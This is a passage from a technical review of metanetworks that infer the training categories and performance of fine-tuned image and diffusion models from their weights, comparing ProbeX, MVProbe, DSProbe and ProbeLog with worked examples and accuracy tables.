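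The results for text sources are weaker than they look for the same reason. For each language model, the researchers first chose at random how many of the 19 sources to leave out of training. Someone who knew only that number could give the same answer, yes or no, for every source and be right about 75% of the time. The best metanetwork scored 62.5%, so it may have recognised few of the individual sources, if any. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) mentions a similar problem in another study of language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the flattened LoRA weights clustered poorly by subject area although changes in the models' activations clustered well.

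Performance was much easier to predict than training data. GL-net explained nearly all the variation in exam accuracy, but the learning rates varied by a factor of 100, so the models probably differed a lot in how much they had learned. Singular values alone predicted accuracy almost as well, which fits this explanation. Predicting how well generated images match their prompts was harder, with GL-net reaching an R² of 0.884, compared with 0.333 for the raw matrices.

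Because uploaders to a hub choose the rank of their LoRAs, it matters that a method works across ranks. Putterman and colleagues also trained only on rank-4 LoRAs and tested on other ranks. GL-net and the full product remained accurate from rank 2 to rank 32 but were worse at rank 1. *W2T* (2026) later supported the general finding for image models. It reports that several simple methods could recover attributes of the training data from LoRAs trained on faces and birds, and concludes that the main difficulty is extracting this information effectively.

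### New trees and the supply of labelled models

A ProbeX classifier for CIFAR-100 can only choose from that dataset's 100 categories, even when given a sibling model fine-tuned on X-rays. Matching weights to text would remove the fixed list. Horwitz and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion, but their preliminary attempts to do the same for the image classifiers failed on held-out classes.

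Horwitz and colleagues say ProbeX's main limitation is that it cannot handle a tree it has not trained on, so every new base model needs a new classifier. They add that training one takes less than ten minutes on a single small graphics card and does not change the existing classifiers. Since a few large trees contain a large share of public models, an auditor could cover many models with a modest number of classifiers.

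The ten minutes cover only one layer, and the auditor does not know in advance which layer is best. ViT-B has 12 blocks with six main weight matrices each, so trying all 72 could take up to 12 hours. That is still little time for a tree with thousands of models.

Obtaining the labelled models takes much more work. ProbeX learned from 700 models per tree with known training categories. Few public trees have nearly that many, because models often lack documentation, which is why ProbeX is needed. An auditor can fine-tune the models, as the researchers did, but if each takes 20 minutes, 700 take almost ten days on one graphics card. The auditor also has to guess what kinds of data and training settings real uploaders use, because a classifier that learned from models trained one way may not work on models trained differently.

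For some purposes, nobody can make the right training examples. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) addresses LoRAs made to generate child sexual abuse material. Its detectors learn only from harmless LoRAs that have known subjects and differ in a relevant property, such as the age of the person depicted. A safety team would then use the detectors to screen uploads. This approach avoids training harmful models, but how well it works depends on how closely the weights of the harmless LoRAs resemble those of the harmful ones.

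Sharing a metanetwork between trees would reduce the number of labelled models needed for each. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces*, report that metanetworks trained on LoRAs of one base model can work on LoRAs of other models from the same family. Shin and colleagues shared most of the metanetwork across the four Model Jungle trees, which reduced the total number of parameters by a factor of about 3.6. However, they trained it on labelled models from all four trees, so their result does not show that an auditor could use it on a fifth tree without training on labelled models from that tree.

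## What linear probes miss and why subtracting the ancestor helps, 2026

ProbeX describes a layer by its responses to 128 probes, which leave out most of the information in the weight matrix. In 2026 two groups tried to improve on it, using the same four trees of image classifiers from the Model Jungle. MVProbe (Multi-View Probe), by Heo and colleagues, adds other kinds of response. DSProbe (DiSplacement Probe), by Shin and colleagues, uses the same kind of response as ProbeX but subtracts the base model's weights before probing.

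### Two matrices with the same response

The smallest example is a layer with two inputs and one output, whose weight matrix is a single row. The row is (1, 0) in the first model and (1, 5) in the second. The probe (1, 0) gives 1·1 + 0·0 = 1 for the first model and 1·1 + 5·0 = 1 for the second. The models differ only in the weight that the probe multiplies by zero, so the rest of the metanetwork receives the same value for both and cannot distinguish them.

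Two different matrices can give the same responses to every probe whenever there are fewer probes than inputs. With 128 probes and 768 inputs, at least 640 independent directions are at right angles to every probe. Adding any of them to a row of the matrix leaves all the responses unchanged.

Heo and colleagues address this with the Gram matrix, the product of a weight matrix with its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). For the row X = (1, 5), the Gram matrix and its response to the same probe are

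$$
X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&25\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\5\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The Gram response for the row (1, 0) is (1, 0), so the two models now look different. The researchers prove that such pairs exist whenever there are fewer independent probes than inputs.

The proof does not show that the blind spot matters in practice. The probes are learned, so they can end up pointing in directions where a network's weights vary with its training data, and the remaining directions may contain nothing useful. Gram matrices also have blind spots, since (1, 5) and (−1, −5) have the same Gram matrix.

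Shin and colleagues extend the argument to responses that multiply by the weights three or more times. They work out exactly when a longer product can separate two matrices that no shorter product can. By their formula, a 768 × 768 layer with 128 probes has such pairs for products of up to 1,281 multiplications. Using 1,281 kinds of response would be impractical, so separating more matrices is not a good enough reason to add a longer product.

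### Four views of one matrix

MVProbe uses four kinds of response, called views. The table shows them for the probe u = (1, 1) and the toy network's matrix W₁, which has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1).

| View | Formula | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | Wu | (3, 2) |
| Columns | Wᵀu | (4, 1) |
| Similarity of rows | WWᵀu | (6, 11) |
| Similarity of columns | WᵀWu | (9, 4) |

ProbeX uses only the row view. Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows, so it measures how much two neurons respond to the same inputs. The rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), for example, have a dot product of 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1, which is small compared with their dot products with themselves, 5 and 10. MVProbe learns a separate set of 128 probes for each view. It avoids building the large Gram matrix by multiplying each probe by Wᵀ and then by W.

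Gram responses tend to differ in size from ordinary ones because they use the weights twice. For a 768 × 768 matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation 0.1, their average squared size is about 15 times that of the row responses, according to Heo and colleagues' formula. MVProbe therefore standardises each view by subtracting the mean of all its responses for that model and dividing by their standard deviation. It then reduces each view to a shorter list of features, joins the four lists and predicts the 100 categories from the combined list.

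Standardisation raised accuracy from 65.9% to 68.8%, averaged over all layers of the four trees. On the chosen layers, rescaling each view to the same overall size without subtracting the mean averaged only 73.4%, compared with 85.9% for standardisation. Both methods balance the views, so balance can't be the whole reason standardisation helps.

The next table gives the accuracy that Heo and colleagues report for the four trees, in per cent.

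| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | 81.61 | 88.08 | 77.11 | 72.54 |
| ProbeX with four times as many probes | 87.16 | 90.33 | 77.26 | 73.25 |
| MVProbe, row view only | 90.42 | 89.09 | 78.35 | 74.17 |
| MVProbe, row and column views | 91.24 | 89.88 | 79.74 | 76.01 |
| MVProbe, two Gram views | 90.22 | 92.04 | 80.57 | 75.82 |
| MVProbe, all four views | 92.24 | 92.33 | 81.62 | 78.29 |

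Combining all four views gave the best results on every tree, but the blind spot does not explain the result on ResNet. The ResNet layer has only 256 inputs, so the larger version of ProbeX, with 512 probes, has enough to recover every weight. It still scored 3.3 percentage points lower than MVProbe's row view alone, which uses the same kind of response. Most of the improvement on ResNet therefore seems to come from standardisation or other differences in the metanetwork. The extra views matter more on the three ViT trees, where the row view alone beat the original ProbeX by only 1.0 to 1.6 points and the other three views added another 3.2 to 4.1.

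Heo and colleagues also looked for the blind spot directly, in one layer per tree where ProbeX performed close to chance. They checked whether models that shared many training categories had more similar representations than models that shared few. Using all four views instead of the row view made this difference clearer for DINO and slightly clearer for ResNet, but less clear for the supervised ViT and MAE.

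In the same layers, the researchers took the 20% of models whose nearest neighbours under the row view were the worst matches. With all four views, 32% to 53% of these models got a clearly better neighbour. But some improvement is likely by chance, because the researchers selected the models for doing badly under one view and then measured them under another.

The evidence that MVProbe is less sensitive to the choice of layer is stronger, since MVProbe beat ProbeX on 311 of the 327 layers tested. Within the attention blocks of the ViT models, the value matrices, which determine what information is passed between parts of an image, tended to be the most informative. On the supervised ViT and MAE, accuracy peaks near the middle of the network when the layers are in their true order. Heo and colleagues report that it is highest in the last third of the layers, but Shin and colleagues point out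 that the collection numbers its layers alphabetically, which puts block 10 straight after block 1.

### Subtracting the base model

When all the models in a tree descend from the same base model, even a linear classifier on raw weights can cancel the base's contribution, so it is not obvious that subtracting the base weights first should help.

A likely reason is that the shared part makes training harder. Suppose the base model's response to a probe is 30, and two of its descendants give 30.1 and 30.3. The raw responses differ by less than 1%, but after subtraction they are 0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU that follows may also matter. It leaves 30.1 and 30.3 unchanged, but after subtraction some models' responses are negative, and it sets those to zero. Shin and colleagues did not test these two explanations separately.

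DSProbe uses the same four views as MVProbe. For the row and column views, it replaces W with the displacement W − W₀. For the other two, it subtracts the base model's Gram matrix from the fine-tuned model's, for example

$$
\Delta_{\text{Gram}} = W^{\top}W - W_0^{\top}W_0 .
$$

Subtracting the base model's Gram matrix from the fine-tuned model's gives a different result from taking the Gram matrix of the displacement. Suppose the base model's row is (1, 0) and fine-tuning changes it to (1, 5), so the displacement is (0, 5). Applying the displacement or its Gram matrix to the probe (1, 0) gives zero. Applying the difference between the two models' Gram matrices gives (1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5), so the change is still detectable.

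### Which reference to subtract

Shin and colleagues compared five versions of the four-view metanetwork to test whether it matters what is subtracted from the weights. One version used the raw weights. The others subtracted a random matrix with the same norm as the base weights, the base weights themselves, the average of the tree's training models, or a learned reference matrix. The learned reference starts at this average and is trained along with the probes. The researchers call this version R-DSProbe, with R for refined. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

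| Subtracted from the weights | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MVProbe) | 91.09 | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |
| Random matrix | 91.19 | 92.28 | 82.46 | 76.82 |
| Base model (DSProbe) | 96.82 | 95.93 | 83.84 | 77.89 |
| Average of the training models | 95.36 | 95.47 | 84.80 | 77.84 |
| Learned reference (R-DSProbe) | 97.33 | 96.51 | 85.24 | 79.11 |

Subtracting a random matrix made little difference on ResNet and the supervised ViT, helped slightly on MAE and hurt slightly on DINO. Subtracting the base model raised accuracy on ResNet from 91.09% to 96.82%, removing almost two-thirds of the errors. Averaged over the four trees, subtracting the base model accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement from MVProbe to R-DSProbe.

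In this comparison, MVProbe and the other versions mostly used different layers, because the researchers chose the best layer for each method. In another experiment they kept the layers the same, and subtracting the base model still raised accuracy on ResNet from 91.73% to 96.50%, so the choice of layer does not explain the gain. The learned reference added almost nothing more, reaching 96.51%.

The researchers also considered whether the reference might just be a useful extra constant. Because probing is linear,

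$$
(W-W_{\text{ref}})\,u = Wu - W_{\text{ref}}\,u ,
$$

subtracting a reference is the same as adding a fixed amount to each response. They therefore let the metanetwork learn these amounts freely instead. Starting from zero, it scored 91.11% on ResNet, practically the same as MVProbe, and did worse than MVProbe on MAE. Starting from the amounts that correspond to subtracting the average model, it scored 96.70% on ResNet but still did worse than the learned reference on all four trees.

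Shin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from subtracting a reference defined as a weight matrix. However, the free amounts with the good starting point achieved 54% to 90% of the learned reference's gain, depending on the tree. The starting point therefore seems to matter more than the form of the reference. We would also expect this if training could in principle cancel the shared part but rarely does so by itself.

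An auditor who does not have the base model's weights can subtract the average model instead. This removes the base weights along with whatever movement the fine-tuned models share, and it requires no learning. Subtracting the average scored at most two points below the learned reference on every tree. The learned reference did about as well when it started from the average as when it started from the base model. But starting it from a random matrix reduced accuracy on ResNet to 89.33%, worse than using the raw weights.

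Accuracy on DINO hardly changed until the researchers used a learned reference. When they tested each view separately, subtracting the base model improved accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of view and tree. The exceptions were DINO's two Gram views, where accuracy fell from 72.16% to 70.48% and from 72.23% to 71.77%. With the learned reference, accuracy was higher than with the raw weights in all 12.

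One possible explanation is that DINO's models share more movement away from their base. Their average differs from the base weights by 4.0% of the base's norm, compared with 1.6% to 2.1% for the other trees. Subtracting the base model leaves this shared movement in place, but subtracting the average removes it completely and did not help DINO either, so it is unclear what the learned reference corrects.

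### Why Gram views help and longer products mostly do not

Shin and colleagues explain the value of the Gram views by what training does to the Gram matrix. Let h be the layer's input for one training example and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. After one small training step with step size η, the Gram matrix changes by approximately

$$
W_{\text{new}}^{\top}W_{\text{new}} - W^{\top}W \approx -\eta\,\big(g h^{\top} + h g^{\top}\big).
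$$

Suppose a layer has a single weight of 2, its input is 1, and the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of output. The loss then rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1 per unit of input, so g = 1. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that the squared weight will change by −0.1 × (1 + 1) = −0.2. The weight actually changes to 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95, so its square falls from 4 to 3.8025, a change of −0.1975.

The change in the Gram matrix therefore depends on the features that reach the layer and on how the task requires them to change, both of which reflect the training data. This is a plausible reason to examine the change, but not to prefer it to the ordinary displacement, which is also a product of the layer's inputs and a gradient, in its case the gradient with respect to the outputs.

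Tests of longer products support the view that separating more matrices is not enough. Shin and colleagues added views with three multiplications to MVProbe and compared it with a control that had as many views but none of the longer products. On ResNet, the version with longer products scored 93.66% and the control scored 92.36%. The longer products made no real difference on the supervised ViT and did slightly worse than the control on MAE and DINO. Adding products of four did not change this pattern. Heo and colleagues had also found small gains on ResNet and the supervised ViT but a loss of 1.9 points on DINO.

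R-DSProbe needs fewer probes than MVProbe, which is further evidence that the blind spot is not the main problem. On ResNet it matched MVProbe's full accuracy with six probes per view instead of 128, even though its row view missed about 250 of the 256 input directions. It needed 24 probes on the supervised ViT, 32 on MAE and 96 on DINO. With a good reference, a few well-chosen directions seem to contain most of the usable information, at least on the first three trees.

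Using fewer probes also makes the metanetwork smaller. At 128 probes per view, R-DSProbe has about 35 million parameters for a 768 × 768 layer, compared with 2.3 million for the original ProbeX and 59 million for the dense classifier. With the 24 probes it needs on the supervised ViT, R-DSProbe has 7.4 million.

### Finding the trees and getting some members wrong

Both the average and the learned reference require the auditor to know which models belong together. To test whether an auditor could work this out from the weights, Shin and colleagues pooled 2,988 models from the three ViT trees without their labels and grouped them with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each model to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its models, and repeats the last two steps.

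The three groups matched the true trees exactly for all three layers tested and in all five runs. When the researchers built the groups from the training models only, each of the 895 remaining models was closest to the centre of its correct group. This is a strong result, but the researchers gave the method the number of trees, and some base models on a public hub are much more alike than the base models of these trees.

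The researchers therefore also tested the effect of wrong groupings. They replaced 5% or 10% of each tree's training models with the models from other trees that were closest to that tree's average. The test models were all genuine members of their trees. The table shows R-DSProbe's accuracy in per cent, with MVProbe's scores on correctly grouped models for comparison.

| Method and share of wrong members | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
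|---|---|---|---|
| R-DSProbe, 0% | 96.27 | 85.36 | 79.07 |
| R-DSProbe, 5% | 93.98 | 82.77 | 76.53 |
| R-DSProbe, 10% | 92.00 | 80.08 | 75.48 |
| MVProbe, 0% | 92.41 | 81.24 | 77.88 |

With 5% wrong members, R-DSProbe's accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, and with 10% it fell by 3.6 to 5.3. At 10%, it was less accurate on all three trees than MVProbe was with correct groups, so sorting errors can remove as much accuracy as subtracting a reference adds. An auditor with badly sorted models may still do better by subtracting a reference, because MVProbe would probably lose accuracy too if its training models included outsiders.

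### Sharing one encoder between trees

About 96% of the metanetwork's parameters are in its encoder, which combines the responses from all the views. When Shin and colleagues shared this encoder between the four trees, average accuracy fell by 2.84 points with raw weights, but only by 1.67 when they subtracted each tree's base model and 1.44 when they subtracted learned references. The shared version with learned references averaged 87.61%, higher than the 85.78% for separate metanetworks on raw weights.

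The researchers suggest that subtracting a reference puts displacements from different trees into a common frame. The results for individual trees only partly support this. With subtraction, the loss from sharing fell from 6.9 points to 1.3 on MAE and from 2.2 to 0.4 on ResNet, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on the supervised ViT and from 1.6 to 2.2 on DINO.

### How often the whole list is right

An accuracy of 97.33% does not mean that R-DSProbe correctly describes 97.33% of the ResNet models. Accuracy is the share of the 100 yes-or-no predictions per model that are right, so R-DSProbe gets an average of 2.7 categories wrong per model. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 100 right would be

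$$
0.9733^{100}\approx 0.067,
$$

or about 7%. For the original ProbeX on the supervised ViT, at 88.5%, the same calculation gives about one model in 200,000.

Errors are probably not independent. For instance, a model trained with a very low learning rate may have changed so little that most of its categories are hard to recover. If errors are concentrated in a few such models, more lists will be completely right than if errors were independent. The average accuracy doesn't show how many lists are completely right, so an auditor who needs complete lists should measure that number directly.

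If R-DSProbe makes as many false inclusions as omissions, its list of 50 categories for a ResNet model contains one or two wrong ones on average. For DINO, at 79.11%, about ten of the 50 would be wrong. A list with that many errors may still be good enough for deciding which models to test first, but it would be poor evidence that a particular model was trained on a particular category.

Small differences between methods are hard to judge across papers, because the same baseline gets different scores. Heo and colleagues measured StatNN at 55.2% on ResNet, well below the scores that Horwitz and colleagues and Shin and colleagues got. On DINO, Heo and colleagues' score for the larger version of ProbeX is 3.4 points above Shin and colleagues', which is more than R-DSProbe's lead over MVProbe on the same tree. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, though in each case the researchers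 ran the competing methods themselves.

The headline scores also depend on choosing a good layer, which Shin and colleagues did using labelled validation models. Among the middle 70% of ResNet's layers, R-DSProbe's median accuracy was 87.7%, and its accuracy on the worst layer was 58.9%. An auditor without labelled models would have no reliable way to pick the layer that gives 97%, and could not train the metanetwork either.

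All of these results concern image models. For the Stable Diffusion LoRAs in the same collection, BA is already the displacement from the base model, so subtracting the base changes nothing, although subtracting a learned reference still can. Shin and colleagues did not test language models but consider them the most promising application, because language models form very large trees and have bigger weight matrices. The method would be harder to set up for them, since fine-tuning hundreds of language models as labelled examples takes far more compute than fine-tuning ViT-B, and text datasets rarely divide into 100 neat categories.

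## Searching a public repository by weights, 2025–2026

A metanetwork that gives yes-or-no answers for the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 can't help someone find a model that recognises lynxes, because lynx is not one of the categories. Hugging Face's search box can only compare the word "lynx" with what uploaders wrote. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) found that about 60% of 1.2 million Hugging Face models had no model card or an empty one.

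Researchers have tried two ways to search for models with a word without relying on model cards. One maps a model's weights into the same space as text, so that a user can compare a query with the weights directly. The other describes each output of a classifier by its responses to a fixed set of images, which requires running every model in the collection.

### Placing weights near words

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Horwitz and colleagues used it so that ProbeX would not be limited to a fixed list of categories. They trained ProbeX on the Stable Diffusion LoRAs in the Model Jungle, each fine-tuned on a few pictures from a single category. ProbeX turns the product BA from one layer of a LoRA into an embedding. Training raises the cosine between this embedding and CLIP's embedding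 of the LoRA's category name, and lowers its cosine with CLIP's embeddings of the other names.

Because CLIP can embed any name, ProbeX can also choose categories that none of its training LoRAs covered, as long as they are on the list of candidates. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and the training LoRAs depict tigers, which CLIP places at (1, 0), and tabby cats, which it places at (0, 1). A new LoRA depicts lynxes, which CLIP places at (0.6, 0.8), and ProbeX gives the LoRA the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 0.8 for tiger, 0.6 for tabby cat and 0.96 for lynx, so ProbeX chooses lynx.

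The table shows how often each method chose the right category, in per cent, for the LoRA sets with 200 and 1,000 categories. The last three rows come from Shin and colleagues, and the rest from Horwitz and colleagues.

| Method | 200 categories, seen | 200 categories, held-out | 1,000 categories, seen | 1,000 categories, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| StatNN with a linear layer | 3.0 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
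| Dense classifier | 80.1 | 70.6 | 38.2 | 34.3 |
| ProbeX | 97.3 | 89.8 | 29.6 | 50.5 |
| ProbeX with 512 probes | 97.9 | 93.3 | 32.2 | 52.8 |
| MVProbe | 99.8 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| R-DSProbe | 99.8 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

On the smaller set, ProbeX already did well and the later methods improved on it slightly. Shin and colleagues consider MVProbe and R-DSProbe comparable there. On the larger set, ProbeX did worse than the dense classifier on seen categories, while MVProbe was nearly always right. R-DSProbe, which here subtracts a learned reference from BA, made roughly half as many errors as MVProbe.

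In the larger set, ProbeX did better on held-out categories than on seen ones because it chose from only 150 candidates for the held-out LoRAs, compared with 850 for the seen ones. If each wrong name independently had a 0.1% chance of scoring higher than the right one, the right name would come first 0.999¹⁴⁹ ≈ 86% of the time with 150 candidates, but only 0.999⁸⁴⁹ ≈ 43% of the time with 850. Relative to guessing, ProbeX did better on the seen categories, where its accuracy was about 250 times the chance rate, than on the held-out ones, where it was 76 times.

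These held-out scores are probably higher than a real search would achieve. Horwitz and colleagues chose the held-out categories at random, and the smaller set is mostly animal breeds, so a held-out breed usually has close relatives among the training categories. Shin and colleagues point out that the held-out categories used to select the final version of each metanetwork largely overlap with those in the test, so the test is not strictly zero-shot, which would require having no information about the new categories. They also selected separate versions for seen and held-out categories, whereas a search engine would need one version to rank all 1,000 names together. That version might favour the names it was trained on.

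Finding LoRAs that match a given name also differs from choosing a name for a given LoRA. If only a few LoRAs on a hub depict lynxes, wrongly matching even a small share of the others to "lynx" could push the real ones out of the top results.

Searching by example is closer to what a user would do. Horwitz and colleagues compared each test LoRA from the 30 held-out categories with reference LoRAs from the same categories, and chose the category of the nearest one. This was right 91.3% of the time with ProbeX embeddings and 83.3% with raw weights, which is surprisingly good for a method with no training. When they instead averaged the distance to the two nearest LoRAs in each category, accuracy fell to 38.9% with raw weights but rose to 93.3% with ProbeX. Heo and colleagues ran a similar test on the larger set, where the nearest neighbour gave the right category 21.2% of the time with ProbeX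 and 94.0% with MVProbe.

*WeightCLIP*, the 2026 method of Asefaw and colleagues, applies a similar kind of alignment to encoders that learn by reconstructing weights.

### Why the Gram views help so much with LoRAs

MVProbe's advantage over ProbeX is much larger on these LoRAs than it was on image classifiers. In each set, Heo and colleagues examined one layer where ProbeX did badly. ProbeX's accuracy on seen categories was 16.0% in the smaller set and 9.4% in the larger one, while MVProbe's was 88.8% and 89.4%. Using the row and column views without the Gram views gave only 13.6% and 9.8%, so the improvement evidently came from the Gram views.

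They attribute this to the information that ordinary responses leave out, but a likely explanation is the way LoRA training begins. B usually starts at zero and A at random values. While B is zero, A has no effect on the model's output and receives no gradient, so much of A may still be random after a short training run. Two LoRAs trained on the same category could then have similar B matrices and unrelated A matrices.

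Take two rank-1 LoRAs that both have the column (1, 2) as B. In the first, A is the row (3, 4), and in the second it is (4, −3). Their products are

$$
W_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\8&-6\end{pmatrix}.
$$

The probe (1, 1) gives the response (7, 14) for the first and (1, 2) for the second. But the Gram matrices that compare rows are identical:

$$
W_1W_1^{\top}=W_2W_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}25&50\\50&100\end{pmatrix}.
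$$

The result is 25BBᵀ, which depends on the squared length of A, 25, but not on its direction. At higher ranks the cancellation is only approximate, because the random rows of A are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal in a space with many dimensions. The Gram matrix that compares columns, WᵀW, still contains the random directions of A.

If this explanation is right, the two Gram views should differ greatly in how well they separate same-category pairs of LoRAs from different-category pairs. Heo and colleagues measured this in the two layers. Row-comparing Gram responses were more similar for a same-category pair than for a different-category pair 92% to 99% of the time. For the column-comparing view, the figure was 50% or 51%, which is chance level.

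This would also explain why ProbeX failed mainly on the larger set. The smaller set has 25 LoRAs per category, which gives ProbeX many examples from which to learn which differences to ignore, but the larger set has only five. If this explanation is right, the Gram view helps by removing irrelevant variation that comes from the random initialization. Its benefit here would then be weak evidence about whether the extra views are worth having for fully fine-tuned models, which have no random A matrix.

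### Why the text matching did not work for classifiers

Horwitz and colleagues also tried to match the weights of image classifiers to text. In preliminary experiments this worked well for seen categories but did not generalise to unseen ones. They suggest that Stable Diffusion is easier because of its cross-attention layers, which combine the text prompt with the image the model is generating. Fine-tuning changes these layers in a way that depends on the prompt. An image classifier never processes text, so renaming its categories would not change its weights.

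The ten layers where ProbeX did best on seen categories in the smaller set were all in cross-attention blocks, which is consistent with this hypothesis. But each classifier also learned 50 categories at once, so the evidence for any single category is much weaker than in a LoRA trained on one subject. Horwitz and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

The prompts may also have made the LoRA task easier than it would be on a hub. The researchers built them from templates such as "a photo of a", presumably followed by the category name. If so, ProbeX may partly be recovering a word used in the prompts rather than what the pictures show. People who personalise an image generator often use a made-up word for the new subject, which would remove this clue.

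Removing the ReLU from ProbeX reduced its accuracy in matching weights to held-out categories in the smaller set from 89.8% to 56.4%, but reduced accuracy on seen categories by only two percentage points. The researchers conclude that a linear version can represent the training categories but that generalising to new ones requires a deeper model.

The choice of layer had a similar effect. The best layer for seen categories was also the best for held-out ones, but the next best was 6.6 points worse on held-out categories. Another layer scored 94.6% on seen categories but only 66.5% on held-out ones. An auditor who chooses a layer by its accuracy on seen categories could therefore pick one that generalises badly.

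Accuracy also depended on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion was originally trained with CLIP, which might have given CLIP an unfair advantage. Replacing CLIP with OpenCLIP, a separately trained version, lowered held-out accuracy only to 86.0%, so the method works without the original encoder. Replacing it with another encoder, BLIP2, lowered accuracy to 56.4%.

### Describing each output by its responses

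ProbeLog, the method in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, probes the whole network but describes each output separately, so models can order their outputs differently. It can therefore match "dog" to an output in both a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats and one that distinguishes dogs from lions.

The method runs each model f on the same images x₁ to xₙ and records the scores at output i:

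$$
\phi(f,i)=\big(f_i(x_1),\,f_i(x_2),\,\ldots,\,f_i(x_n)\big).
$$

These scores are logits, the classifier's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. ProbeLog subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation because models produce logits on different scales. The probes are ordinary photographs rather than learned inputs. In the main experiments, Kahana and colleagues used 4,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

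As a first check, the researchers took ten ViT models with different pre-training and fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10. Outputs for the same category tended to correlate across models, more strongly than different outputs of the same model did. This is encouraging because these models do not share an ancestor, whereas ProbeX requires models that do.

To search with text, ProbeLog uses CLIP to compare the query with each photograph, then standardises these similarities in the same way. The results should roughly match the scores of a classifier for that word. The table gives a made-up example with four images; standardised values are in brackets.

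| Image | Similarity to "dog" | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a sofa | 0.30 (1.15) | 9 (1.21) | −1 (−1.07) |
| Dog in a park | 0.28 (0.82) | 7 (0.73) | 1 (−0.53) |
| Bus | 0.18 (−0.82) | 1 (−0.73) | 9 (1.60) |
| Pizza | 0.16 (−1.15) | −1 (−1.21) | 3 (0.00) |

ProbeLog then measures the distance between the query and each output, using only the images where the query has its highest values. With the top two images here, the distance is 0.11 for the first output and 2.60 for the second, so the first is the better match for "dog".

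Ignoring the other images makes the search much more accurate. Kahana and colleagues suggest that a classifier's scores are reliable only for images it is confident about. Whether a dog detector scores a bus lower than a pizza has little to do with dogs. When they used all the images, the share of text searches with a correct first result fell from 43.8% to 16.9% on the main test collection. Without standardisation, it fell to zero.

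### Tests on trained and downloaded classifiers

Kahana and colleagues built two collections for testing ProbeLog. For the first, they trained 1,500 classifiers, each on 15 to 200 randomly chosen ImageNet categories. Most started from one of 49 pre-trained models, and a tenth from random weights. Together, these classifiers have more than 85,000 outputs. The second collection has 71 classifiers that users had uploaded to Hugging Face, with just over 400 outputs. The researchers decided by hand which labels could match a search. For instance, "Siamese cat" could match a search for "cat", but "husky" could not match one for "golden retriever".

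| Query | Collection searched | First result correct | Correct result in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a trained model | Trained models | 72.8% | 92.6% |
| Output of a hub model | Trained models | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Output of a trained model | Hub models | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| Text | Trained models | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Text | Hub models | 34.0% | 53.7% |

A user who typed a word and checked the first five results from the hub models would find a suitable one slightly more than half the time. This is useful for a method that needs no model card, labelled training models or family tree. But on average, only 20.8% of the first five results were relevant. This may be partly because the collection is small, since a concept with only one matching output cannot score above 20% on this measure.

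It is hard to predict from these figures how the method would do on a whole hub. The trained collection averages about 85 outputs per concept, so a search has many chances to find a correct one. A real hub would have many matches for "dog" and perhaps none for a rare beetle, along with millions of irrelevant outputs. The researchers also chose and downloaded the 71 hub models manually, which probably excluded broken files.

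The images have to resemble the concept to some extent. Using ImageNet photographs instead of COCO raised the share of text searches with a correct first result from 43.8% to 55.4% on the trained models, whose categories come from ImageNet, but made almost no difference on the hub models. Pictures generated by Stable Diffusion worked slightly better than COCO on both collections. Artificial patterns of overlapping shapes were nearly useless, at 1.0% and 1.6% on the two collections. The researchers expect that medical concepts would need a different set of images, since COCO contains nothing like them.

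ProbeLog's matches are evidence about a model's behaviour, such as whether one of its outputs responds strongly to pictures of dogs, whatever its training data was. This is closer to what a user wants than a guess about training categories. However, the matches do not measure accuracy, so someone choosing between twenty dog classifiers would still need to test them on labelled pictures.

### The cost of running every model

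ProbeLog runs each model on a fixed set of photographs and never inspects the weights, although the paper's subtitle describes it as search "from weights". It therefore needs a working copy of each model, including the code to load it and the right way to prepare the images. Like ordinary testing, it is likely to miss a backdoor, because the photographs are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

To reduce computation, Kahana and colleagues show each model only a random selection of the images and estimate the missing scores. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each output and a column for each image, then assume that every row is a combination of a few common patterns. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of one pattern. If one output's scores for three images are 2, 4 and 6, and another's scores for the first two are 1 and 2, its missing third score should be 3. Film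 recommendation services use the same technique, called collaborative filtering, to predict a viewer's ratings from those of other viewers.

On the trained models, showing each one its own random 4% of 8,000 images (320 images) worked as well as showing every model the same 15% (1,200 images). The technique still needs a few hundred images per model to work.

Kahana and colleagues say they lacked the resources to probe a million models. If a graphics card could process 1,000 images per second, running 320 images through each of a million models would take about four days, not counting the time to load the models. Downloading them may be the bigger obstacle. The 1,500 trained models take up 400 GB, so a million of the same average size would need about 267 TB. ProbeX needs only one layer from each file. Once the models have been run, searching requires few resources, because the descriptions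 of all 85,000 outputs take up 1.4 GB even with 8,000 images.

### How much of a hub these methods reach

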